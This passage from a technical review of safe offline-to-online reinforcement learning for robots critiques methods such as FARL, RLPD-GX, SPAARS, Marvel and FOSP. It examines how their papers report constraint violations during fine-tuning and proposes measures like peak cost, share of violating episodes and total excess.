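Here $\chi$ is the permitted probability of failure, $\zeta$ is the sampling error and $\Delta$ is the average overestimate in the critic's comparison of actions. The last term is the one from CPO's bound, except that $\epsilon$ is now the largest change in expected future failures. Overestimation tightens the bound. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\kappa=0.01$ as before, the last term is about $1400\,\epsilon$ and the overestimate subtracts $100\,\Delta$, so the average overestimate must be about 14 times the largest true change to cancel the last term.

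The experiments covered five simulated tasks, including driving around traps, pushing a block without toppling it and walking on four legs. With $\chi=0.03$, the method cut failure rates during training by up to 50% compared with earlier safe-exploration methods, with similar or better reward. CPO and an ensemble-based critic also eventually approached zero failures, but took longer.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues still saw quite a few failures with $\chi$ set to zero, which they attributed to the critic's large errors early in training. The failure rate fell below the chosen limit after about 500 episodes. The critic learns online from a signal that only marks failures, so without earlier data, the agent has to fail a few times before the critic can predict failures. The method can also start from logged data, which seems essential on a real robot.

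### Failure-Aware RL

*Failure-Aware RL*, from January 2026, applies the idea to robot arms that learn from demonstrations and then fine-tune live. Its method, FARL, targets failures that require a person to step in, such as breaking a glass or pushing an object out of reach. Before live learning, FARL trains a task policy on task demonstrations and a recovery policy on demonstrations of recovering from near-failures. It also trains a world model on task and failure demonstrations to predict the next state and whether an action breaks a constraint.

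When the task policy proposes an action, the world model simulates that action and the policy's next few steps. With $\hat c_{t+i}$ as the predicted violation $i$ steps ahead, the estimate is

$$C_H=\sum_{i=0}^{H}\gamma_{\text{risk}}^{\,i}\,\hat c_{t+i}.$$

Suppose the model predicts 0 for the proposed action, 0.1 for the next step and 0.3 for the one after, and $\gamma_{\text{risk}}=0.9$. Then $C_H=0.09+0.243\approx 0.33$. If the threshold is 0.2, $C_H$ exceeds it and the recovery policy takes over for this step. The recovery policy and the world model stay frozen during fine-tuning. The recovery policy is frozen because failure data are scarce.

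Only the task policy learns live, through proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO compares an executed action's result with what the policy normally achieves and calls the difference the advantage $A$. It then maximises the average of

$$\min\big(\rho A,\;\text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big),$$

where $\rho$ is the action's new probability divided by its old one. With $\epsilon=0.2$, the policy gains nothing by making a good action more than 20% likelier in one round. FARL includes the recovery actions in this training data, so a successful rescue makes the task policy more likely to choose that action itself. The lesson may sink in slowly. If the task policy would have picked the rescue once in 1,000 tries, a 20% increase makes it 1.2 in 1,000. PPO also assumes that the policy in training chose the actions, which isn't true of the rescues.

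The simulated tests used four tasks and a million steps of fine-tuning. In Bounded Push and Bounded Soccer, the arm must keep a puck or a ball inside a boundary. In Fragile Push Wall, it must not knock a fragile object against a wall, and in Obstructed Push, it must avoid a vase. On average, FARL had 43.6% fewer episodes with a failure than Uni-O4, the same fine-tuning method without a filter. The table compares FARL with two variants, one that uses Recovery RL's critic instead of the world model and one that plans its escapes with the world model instead of using a recovery policy.

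| Episodes with a failure | FARL | Recovery RL's critic | Planned escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded Push | 951 | 1,251 | 1,112 |
| Bounded Soccer | 879 | 1,687 | 2,023 |
| Fragile Push Wall | 3,393 | 4,234 | 3,753 |
| Obstructed Push | 1,915 | 2,175 | 2,229 |

FARL did best on every task, though its failure count in Obstructed Push varied by about 700 between runs, so the differences there may be due to chance. Recovery RL's critic uses a simple network to estimate risk over the rest of the episode. The swap therefore changes both the look-ahead and the type of model, so it isn't clear which matters. FARL also still failed often, with one failed episode for every 295 steps in Fragile Push Wall.

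Three constrained algorithms, including CPO and PPO with a Lagrange multiplier, earned poor returns when they fine-tuned the same offline policy. In Bounded Push, their average returns were between 95 and 421, against 4,594 for FARL. Chen and colleagues had similar trouble when they passed an offline policy to an ordinary constrained learner. But the comparison with FARL covers only returns, so the three algorithms may have failed less often than FARL.

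On a real Franka arm, FARL was fine-tuned for 50 episodes on each of three tasks and reduced failures by 73.1% on average compared with Uni-O4. This figure counts failed steps, whereas the simulated results count failed episodes. *Failure-Aware RL* also reports an 11.3% performance gain, which matches FARL's average improvement over its own starting level. Uni-O4 improved by 15% by the same calculation, but FARL started higher, and it finished higher on two of the three tasks.

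The failure count excludes failures the team caused beforehand to collect data. For the real robot, a person steered the arm into failures by remote control, which took 10 to 20 minutes per task. In simulation, the team added noise to the offline policy and recorded between 20,000 and 200,000 steps from the resulting failures. I think a few deliberate, supervised failures are acceptable if they reduce unplanned ones, as long as the objects are cheap. Nobody could collect such demonstrations for a robot that works around people.

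*Failure-Aware RL* also includes a theorem about reward. It shows that replacing risky actions improves performance if safe actions have a higher average advantage than risky ones and the recovery policy nearly always finds a safe action. This result follows almost directly from the assumptions. A risky shortcut that usually succeeds would violate the first assumption.

### What "provably safe" means in RLPD-GX

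A filter can also use a fixed rule instead of a learned critic. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Guardian*, give their system, RLPD-GX, a function that labels each action in each state as permitted or forbidden. The learner pursues reward freely, and a "guardian" projects each proposal onto the permitted set $\mathcal A_{\text{safe}}(s)$ by executing

$$a^{\text{exec}}=\arg\min_{a'\in\mathcal A_{\text{safe}}(s)}\lVert a'-a\rVert^2,$$

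the permitted action closest to the proposal $a$. If the rule allows pushes of strength 3 or less near a boundary line and the learner proposes 5, the ball gets a push of 3.

Cai, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Provably Safe Offline-to-Online RL*, presented the system at ACL, a computational linguistics conference. Despite the new title, the proof they describe is still one of convergence. It concerns the update

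$$(\mathcal TQ)(s,a)=r+\gamma\,\mathbb E\Big[\max_{a'\in\mathcal A_{\text{safe}}(s')}Q(s',a')\Big].$$

Applying this update to two different sets of estimates reduces the largest gap between them to at most $\gamma$ times its previous size. Repeated updates therefore converge to a single answer, the value of the best policy that uses only permitted actions. The 2025 proof assumes finitely many states and actions and exact updates, so it doesn't apply to a neural network.

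The convergence proof holds for any rule that permits at least one action in every state, so convergence does not guarantee safety. The rule could permit every action, or only actions that cause collisions.

The guardian never executes a forbidden action, so the robot's safety depends on how accurately the rule identifies unsafe actions. This works well for some harms. An engineer can specify how far a finger joint may bend and enforce that limit from the first live step, without any training data. A rule for the ball is harder to write because whether a push is safe depends on the ball's speed and the floor. If the ball is sliding too fast, there may be no safe action left, which would violate the assumption that every state has one.

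The experiments also show violations. In a test after training on the game Seaquest, the median time to the first violation was 9,634 steps with the guardian, compared with 4,156 for a filter based on a classifier. Since violations still occurred with the guardian, its rule was either incomplete or not always enforced. Most of the other results are game scores, such as 3,062 in Seaquest, compared with 1,894 without a guard. The actions in these games are joystick moves and button presses, so it isn't obvious what the "closest" permitted action would be.

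### Familiar actions and safe actions

Some methods try to keep the robot safe by restricting it to familiar actions. In *SPAARS*, Swaminathan and Hazra (2026) train an autoencoder on logged actions and freeze its decoder. Early in online learning, the policy chooses a short code, and the decoder turns it into an action like those in the log. Swaminathan and Hazra describe the resulting behaviour as safe by construction and say the guarantee is strongest when the demonstrations were safe.

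An action's familiarity doesn't determine its cost. If a log contains many unsafe runs, a familiarity test permits a costly push across the line because similar pushes were logged. It also blocks a gentle, harmless push in a direction that nobody logged. An accurate cost critic would do the reverse. SPAARS can't distinguish familiarity from cost because its formal problem has a reward but no cost or cost limit.

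Safe demonstrations make unsafe actions less likely but don't rule them out. A logged action was safe in the state where the demonstrator took it, but the decoder also produces actions for states that the log doesn't contain. For example, a full-strength push may be safe in the middle of the circle but unsafe near the edge.

The restriction is also temporary, since a policy confined to the decoder's actions can't be more precise than the decoder. Once exploration stops turning up anything new, the robot executes

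$$(1-\alpha)\,a_{\text{decoded}}+\alpha\,a_{\text{raw}},$$

where $a_{\text{raw}}$ comes from an unrestricted policy and $\alpha$ rises from 0 to 1. An average of two safe actions can be unsafe. If one policy steers left around a pillar and the other steers right, the average goes straight into it. Swaminathan and Hazra prove that the blend starts close to the decoded action, because the unrestricted policy has been imitating it. But that policy switches from imitation to maximising reward when the handover begins, so the bound soon stops applying.

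On a simulated hopping robot, normalised return started at about 55, dipped during the handover and then reached 92.7. Swaminathan and Hazra measured returns, not costs, so the dip could reflect clumsy movement, repeated falls or something in between.

Another version of SPAARS never stops using the restricted policy. It uses the unrestricted policy only where that policy's predicted return is higher by a set margin and several critics roughly agree on the prediction. Requiring agreement is a sensible precaution against unreliable predictions about unfamiliar actions. SPAARS applies this test only to reward, but it could also be applied to cost.

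### Errors in new states

A learned filter relies on a critic that is least reliable in new states, and those states are the reason for learning online. If the ball reaches a stretch of floor where the critic flags only 30 of every 100 dangerous actions at a threshold of 0.2, the average cost in the earlier example rises from 15 to 35. *Learning to be Safe* leaves such out-of-distribution queries to future work.

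One approach is to overestimate risk where data are sparse, as Bharadhwaj and colleagues do. Another is to predict where the agent will explore and collect examples of failure there in advance. FARL does this with noisy simulated runs, but these can't cover dangers that nobody anticipated.

A filter can also fall back on a policy already known to be cautious. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) start with such a policy, obtained from logs or a simulator, and learn a probabilistic model of the environment. Their method, SOOPER, explores optimistically but returns to the cautious policy when exploring looks too risky under pessimistic assumptions. They prove that the agent stays safe throughout learning and bound the total reward it loses. This justifies the term "provably safe" much better than a proof of convergence does. But because two different environments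 can produce the same logs, any such proof must still assume something about the environment that the logs alone can't confirm.

### Errors that the filter preserves

Blocking also withholds data that would correct some of the critic's errors. If the critic misses a dangerous push, the ball leaves the zone, and the record of that exit can correct the estimate. But if the critic wrongly blocks a harmless push, that push is never tried, so the error can last indefinitely. A critic that keeps learning while it blocks actions will therefore tend to correct its missed dangers but not its false alarms. SQRL and FARL freeze their risk models, so they correct neither kind of error during fine-tuning. The cube-turning hand's caution is consistent with uncorrected false alarms, though *Learning to be Safe* doesn't test that explanation.

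SQRL does the risky testing earlier, by practising close to the threshold in a setting where failures are tolerable. If no such setting exists, the agent can use part of its safety margin for testing by randomly allowing an occasional blocked action, much as it could mix an untested policy with a known one. This is reasonable when the potential harm is something like motor wear, but not when it includes injuries.

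Filtering actions can also leave errors in the reward critic. Cai and colleagues trained SAC on three Atari games with a filter on its actions but ordinary training targets. Performance collapsed partway through training, although the agent still went a long time before its first violation. The targets included the estimated values of actions that the filter would never allow. The agent never tried those actions, so it could not correct overestimates of their value, as in offline training. RLPD-GX avoids this problem by computing targets only from permitted actions, and it kept improving in the same test.

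### Dependence on the filter

A policy that trains behind a filter may never learn to act safely without it. If the filter turns every push of 5 into a push of 3, the ball never leaves the zone, so training does not discourage the policy from proposing 5. If the filter were then removed, the policy's next push of 5 would be carried out and could send the ball out of the zone.

Some methods also train the policy to propose safer actions. SQRL adds a Lagrange multiplier that penalises the policy for proposing actions with a high estimated risk, and Bharadhwaj and colleagues use their critic to constrain the policy update. FARL trains the task policy on the rescues. The policy update in RLPD-GX has no safety term and still includes forbidden actions when it searches for the one with the highest estimated value.

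The alternative is to leave the filter on permanently. The policy's dependence on it then does little harm, provided that the engineer tests the two as one system and plans for sensor failures. Anyone who intends to remove the filter should first measure how often the policy proposes actions that would break the rules. Cai and colleagues tracked this rate over the first 20,000 training steps to compare ways of sampling data, and found that it fell faster when the learner began with short runs of consecutive frames. Measuring the same rate at the end of fine-tuning would show whether the filter can be removed.

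## What published experiments show about violations during the transition

An offline policy becomes a live controller when it collects its first new episode. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that the policy must meet online safety requirements from then on. Checking whether a method meets them requires constraint costs from the first live episode onward, but most of the main papers report other results instead.

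| Method | Earliest live cost given as a number | Other evidence about training |
|---|---|---|
| Marvel | After 300 episodes, or 2,400 on two tasks | Curves without step zero; best reward against total cost |
| FOSP | Before the first update, then after 20,000 steps | Curves; average cost over all of training |
| GOLD | End of training | Curves for two of nine tasks |
| RBGA | None | Curves averaged over three runs |

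### Marvel's two checkpoints

Chen and colleagues report Marvel's average cost over five runs at two points, a fifth of the way through training and at the end. The cost limit is 20 in every task.

| Task | Offline policy | First checkpoint | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| BallCircle | 11.0 | 19.2 | 19.8 |
| BallRun | 3.0 | 5.8 | 5.5 |
| CarCircle | 14.0 | 18.8 | 19.5 |
| CarRun | 72.0 | 17.0 | 18.2 |
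| AntCircle | 39.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| HalfCheetah | 17.0 | 19.2 | 20.0 |
| BallCircle, BEAR-Lag | 19.0 | 19.2 | 15.2 |
| CarRun, BEAR-Lag | 17.0 | 60.0 | 19.2 |

The last two rows use BEAR-Lag instead of CPQ for offline training. In CarRun, the BEAR-Lag policy began online training with a cost of 17, within the limit. After 300 live episodes its cost was 60, compared with 38.1 for the plain warm start, but it was back within the limit by the end. Chen and colleagues write that Marvel kept its cost below the threshold in this task, but that is true only of the second checkpoint, at the end of training. If 60 was typical of those 300 episodes, the total cost above the limit was about 12,000, or 17 times that of the early-spike run.

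The other rows look much better, but they don't cover the first 300 episodes. The early-spike run would pass this test easily because its ten bad episodes end during the fourth update, so both checkpoints would show a cost of 10. Chen and colleagues refer to their training curves for the initial spike but give no number for its height or length. The curves leave out step zero, so readers have to get the starting cost from the table.

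The spike was probably short in BallCircle and CarCircle, where Chen and colleagues describe performance as near-optimal after 20 updates, or 60 episodes. HalfCheetah's first checkpoint comes after 2,400 episodes of 1,000 steps each, so it is harder to tell what happened early in training.

The number of live episodes Chen and colleagues ran in BallCircle is unclear. At three episodes per update, 500 updates would make 1,500 episodes, or 300,000 steps. Elsewhere they give the total as 120,000 steps, which is 600 episodes, and their pseudocode collects one episode before a series of updates.

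Many episodes can also exceed the limit when the mean cost is just under it. If BallCircle's episode costs followed a bell curve with a mean of 19.2 and a standard deviation of 5, about 44% of episodes would exceed the limit of 20. Each violation would be slight, but the total excess over the 1,200 episodes between the checkpoints would be about 1,900, compared with 700 for the early spike. Chen and colleagues rightly call PID control with fixed gains unsafe for the same reason, but they don't report the share of violating episodes for Marvel either.

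When it started from a better offline policy in BallCircle, Marvel exceeded the limit at both checkpoints, at 20.5 and then 20.9. The violation is minor, as Chen and colleagues say, but 400 further updates didn't correct it, although they say a few can. They also report that Marvel improved neither reward nor cost much in AntRun, one of four tasks for which they publish only curves.

### Best reward against cumulative cost

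Chen and colleagues also plot the highest reward so far against the total cost of all live episodes so far. Marvel reaches any given reward at the lowest total cost. This is useful evidence about the transition because every early collision stays in the total, however cautious the method later becomes.

The plot doesn't involve the cost limit, however, so, like the cost rate, it can't distinguish the early-spike run from one in which the robot incurs a cost of 18 in every episode.

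The highest reward may also come from an unsafe policy. In BallRun, the run that learned from scratch had a reward of 1,055.9 and a cost of 75.4 at the first checkpoint, and ended with a reward of 315.2 and a cost of 5.6. Because the plot uses the highest reward so far, it would show at least 1,055.9 for this run until the end, even though the policy that earned it was unsafe. A better version would plot only rewards from policies that met the limit, against total excess cost.

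### FOSP's averages

Cao and colleagues come closest to covering the transition in numbers. They report FOSP's average cost before fine-tuning and at five later points. In PointGoal1, the average cost more than doubled in the first 20,000 steps.

Their summary measure does not show that rise. They call it cost regret, but it subtracts neither a limit nor the cost of a better policy, so it is the same as Ray and colleagues' cost rate.

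Joining the published PointGoal1 points with straight lines, we estimate that episode cost averaged about 0.65 over the 500,000 steps, less than half the starting policy's 1.45. This average hides an early rise above the starting policy's cost, because about two thirds of the total cost fell in the first fifth of the run.

The scale of a plot can also hide a rise in cost. Cao and colleagues compare FOSP with DreamerV3, whose cost reached about 85 in this task. On an axis tall enough for DreamerV3, FOSP's early rise takes up about 2% of the height. Cao and colleagues also include a plot without DreamerV3, which makes the rise easier to see.

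The FOSP paper also warns that, because the method constrains expected cost, it may occasionally leave the safe region if costs have a long tail, like those of the rare-skid policy. An average cost can't show whether that happened.

### Twenty trials on a real robot

Cao and colleagues also fine-tuned FOSP on a real Franka arm, which had to touch a target without hitting obstacles. A person had steered the arm in all 200 logged runs, 50 of which included a collision. The team then set three new tasks by changing the obstacles' shape, changing the target or adding obstacles. Fine-tuning lasted only 40 update steps. The table shows how often the arm hit an obstacle.

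| Task | Before fine-tuning | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 40% | 20% |
| 2 | 50% | 45% | 30% |
| 3 | 60% | 40% | 20% |

Success rates rose as well, from between 20% and 40% to between 50% and 65%.

Each percentage comes from 20 trials, so a rate of 20% means four collisions and a rate of 40% means eight. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 6% to 44% with four collisions and 19% to 64% with eight. Cao and colleagues do not report these intervals.

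With the tasks pooled, the arm collided in 32 of 60 trials before fine-tuning, 25 during it and 14 afterwards. If the trials were independent, chance alone would rarely produce a fall from 32 to 14, so the experiment is decent evidence that fine-tuning made the final policies safer. The fall from 32 to 25 could easily be chance, so there is only weak evidence that the arm was any safer while it was learning.

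It is also unclear whether the trials counted "during" fine-tuning are the ones the robot learned from or separate tests of a half-trained policy. The arm hit an obstacle in at least 40% of these trials, although Cao and colleagues write elsewhere that FOSP can learn these tasks with zero constraint violations. Their claim may be true of the runs they illustrate.

### GOLD, RBGA and failure counts

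Li and colleagues give GOLD's final performance in a table and show cost curves for Car-Circle and Car-Button. They say that GOLD keeps cost below the threshold, but they don't give the threshold's value, so readers can't count violations. In Car-Push, the guide had a cost of 58.9 and GOLD finished at 17.4, but the table doesn't show how long the cost took to fall.

Yu and colleagues plot RBGA's mean cost over three runs but do not report the peak cost or the number of violations. They measure training in iterations, so a curve plotted this way leaves out the roughly 6,700 live episodes before the first iteration.

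Some of their captions also describe the results as coming from "online testing". If this means separate test episodes, the curves show how well the policy performed at each stage, but not what happened to the simulated robots while they collected data.

*Failure-Aware RL* has the most direct measure of harm, a cumulative count of failures during fine-tuning. An engineer can multiply this count by the price of a broken object to estimate the cost of the damage. But FARL's total of 951 failures in Bounded Push doesn't show whether most of them came in the first 50,000 steps or at a steady rate throughout. An engineer could supervise a short dangerous period much more easily than a million steps.

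### How averaging flattens a spike

Even within a single update, Marvel averages cost over three episodes, so if one episode has a cost of 60 and the other two have none, the average is 20.

Averaging over runs does more damage. Suppose five runs normally have a cost of 10, and each has one spike that lasts ten updates at a cost of 110. The spikes come at different times and start at least 20 updates apart. At three episodes per update, every run has 30 violations and a total excess of 2,700. But the mean over the five runs never rises above

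$$\frac{110+4\times 10}{5}=30 .$$

Smoothing this curve with a 20-update moving average then gives a peak of 20, so the plotted line stays within the limit throughout training, although none of the five runs did.

Spikes at the start of fine-tuning tend to coincide across runs, so averaging over runs hides them less than in this example, but smoothing still hides them. If the cost jumps to 110 for three updates, an exponential average that starts at 10 and gives each new value a weight of 10% rises only to 37.

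Averaging across runs can also hide a single bad one. If four runs settle at a cost of 5 and one settles at 70, the mean is 18. A shaded band of one standard deviation would reach up to 44, which hints at a problem but is still 26 below the bad run.

A small number of runs may miss the bad ones. If one run in five fails badly, the chance of seeing no such failure is 51% with three runs and 33% with five. Changing the random seed also doesn't cover every source of variation. Chen and colleagues start all their methods from the same offline policy, so the spread between seeds is little guide to what would happen with a different log. Their separate test with offline policies of different quality is more informative about that.

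### How many clean episodes are enough

Suppose a robot fine-tunes for 300 episodes and never exceeds its limit. If its true violation rate were $p$ in every episode, the probability of this clean record would be $(1-p)^{300}$. Setting that equal to 5% gives

$$p=1-0.05^{1/300}\approx 0.01 .$$

If a policy completes $n$ episodes without a violation, its violation rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. After 300 such episodes, the bound is about 1%, and a robot that runs 200 episodes a day at that rate averages two violations a day. Supporting a claim of at most one violation per 1,000 episodes takes 3,000 episodes without a violation, and 20 such trials on a real arm would only rule out rates above 14%.

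Comparisons also need large samples. If a new method halves a violation rate of 10%, an experimenter needs about 430 episodes with each method to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

The bound is weaker still when the policy is learning, because it then applies to the average rate over the 300 episodes, under all the policies the robot ran in them. The next update produces a policy that the robot did not run in any of those episodes.

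### What to report

A reader could judge a transition from five measures:

- **Peak cost.** The highest cost of any single episode, and the highest average over a short window such as 20 episodes. Peaks tend to grow with the number of episodes, so a fair comparison uses the same number for each method.
- **Share of violating episodes.** The number of episodes above the limit, the number of episodes in total, and a confidence interval.
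- **Total excess.** Calculated from the costs of single episodes, not from averages.
- **Time to recovery.** The number of live episodes until the windowed average comes within the limit and stays there until training ends. If a run never recovers, the report should say so and keep the run in the results.
- **Worst run.** All of the above for the worst seed, next to the average over seeds.

The count has to begin with the first live episode, including any that the agent collects before its first update. It should use training episodes rather than test episodes, because tests often switch off the randomness that makes exploration risky. The simplest solution would be to publish the cost of every episode, so that anyone could calculate all five measures for any limit. For one of Marvel's BallCircle runs, that would be at most 1,500 numbers.

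Running the frozen offline policy for the same number of episodes would also help. Without that comparison, a reader can't tell which violations fine-tuning caused and which would have happened anyway.

### The case for current practice

Simulated failures harm nobody, so a team that finishes training in a simulator, as Yu and colleagues did with their cube-grasping hand, can focus on final performance. Chen and colleagues state that their main criterion is how quickly a method finds a good, safe policy with little interaction, and it is reasonable to judge their work by that aim.

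Learning quickly can also reduce total harm, because a short period of severe violations can add up to less than a long period of moderate ones. In BallCircle, learning from scratch had a cost of 88.9 per episode after 300 episodes. If that was typical of the period, its total excess was about 20,700. Marvel was near its best after 60 episodes of 200 steps. Even if the robot had spent every step of those 60 episodes outside the zone, at a cost of 1 per step, its total excess would have been 10,800, about half as much.

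Fine-tuning is sometimes safer than keeping the offline policy. The offline CarRun policy trained with CPQ had a cost of 72, so running it for 1,500 episodes would have accumulated about 78,000 in cost above the limit. Marvel reduced the cost to 17.0 by the first checkpoint and lost almost no reward. In BallCircle, by contrast, the offline policy had an average cost of 11, and fine-tuning risked increasing it to raise the reward from 166 to about 600. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how many violations occurred and how much harm a violation would do in the real task.

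I find this defence convincing as a reason to accept some early violations in a simulator, and for some tasks outside it, but it doesn't justify leaving those violations out of the results. Supporting the claim that faster learning reduces total harm requires measuring total harm. This would take no new experiments, because Marvel's controller already uses the cost of each live episode to set the multiplier. The team only has to save those numbers during training.
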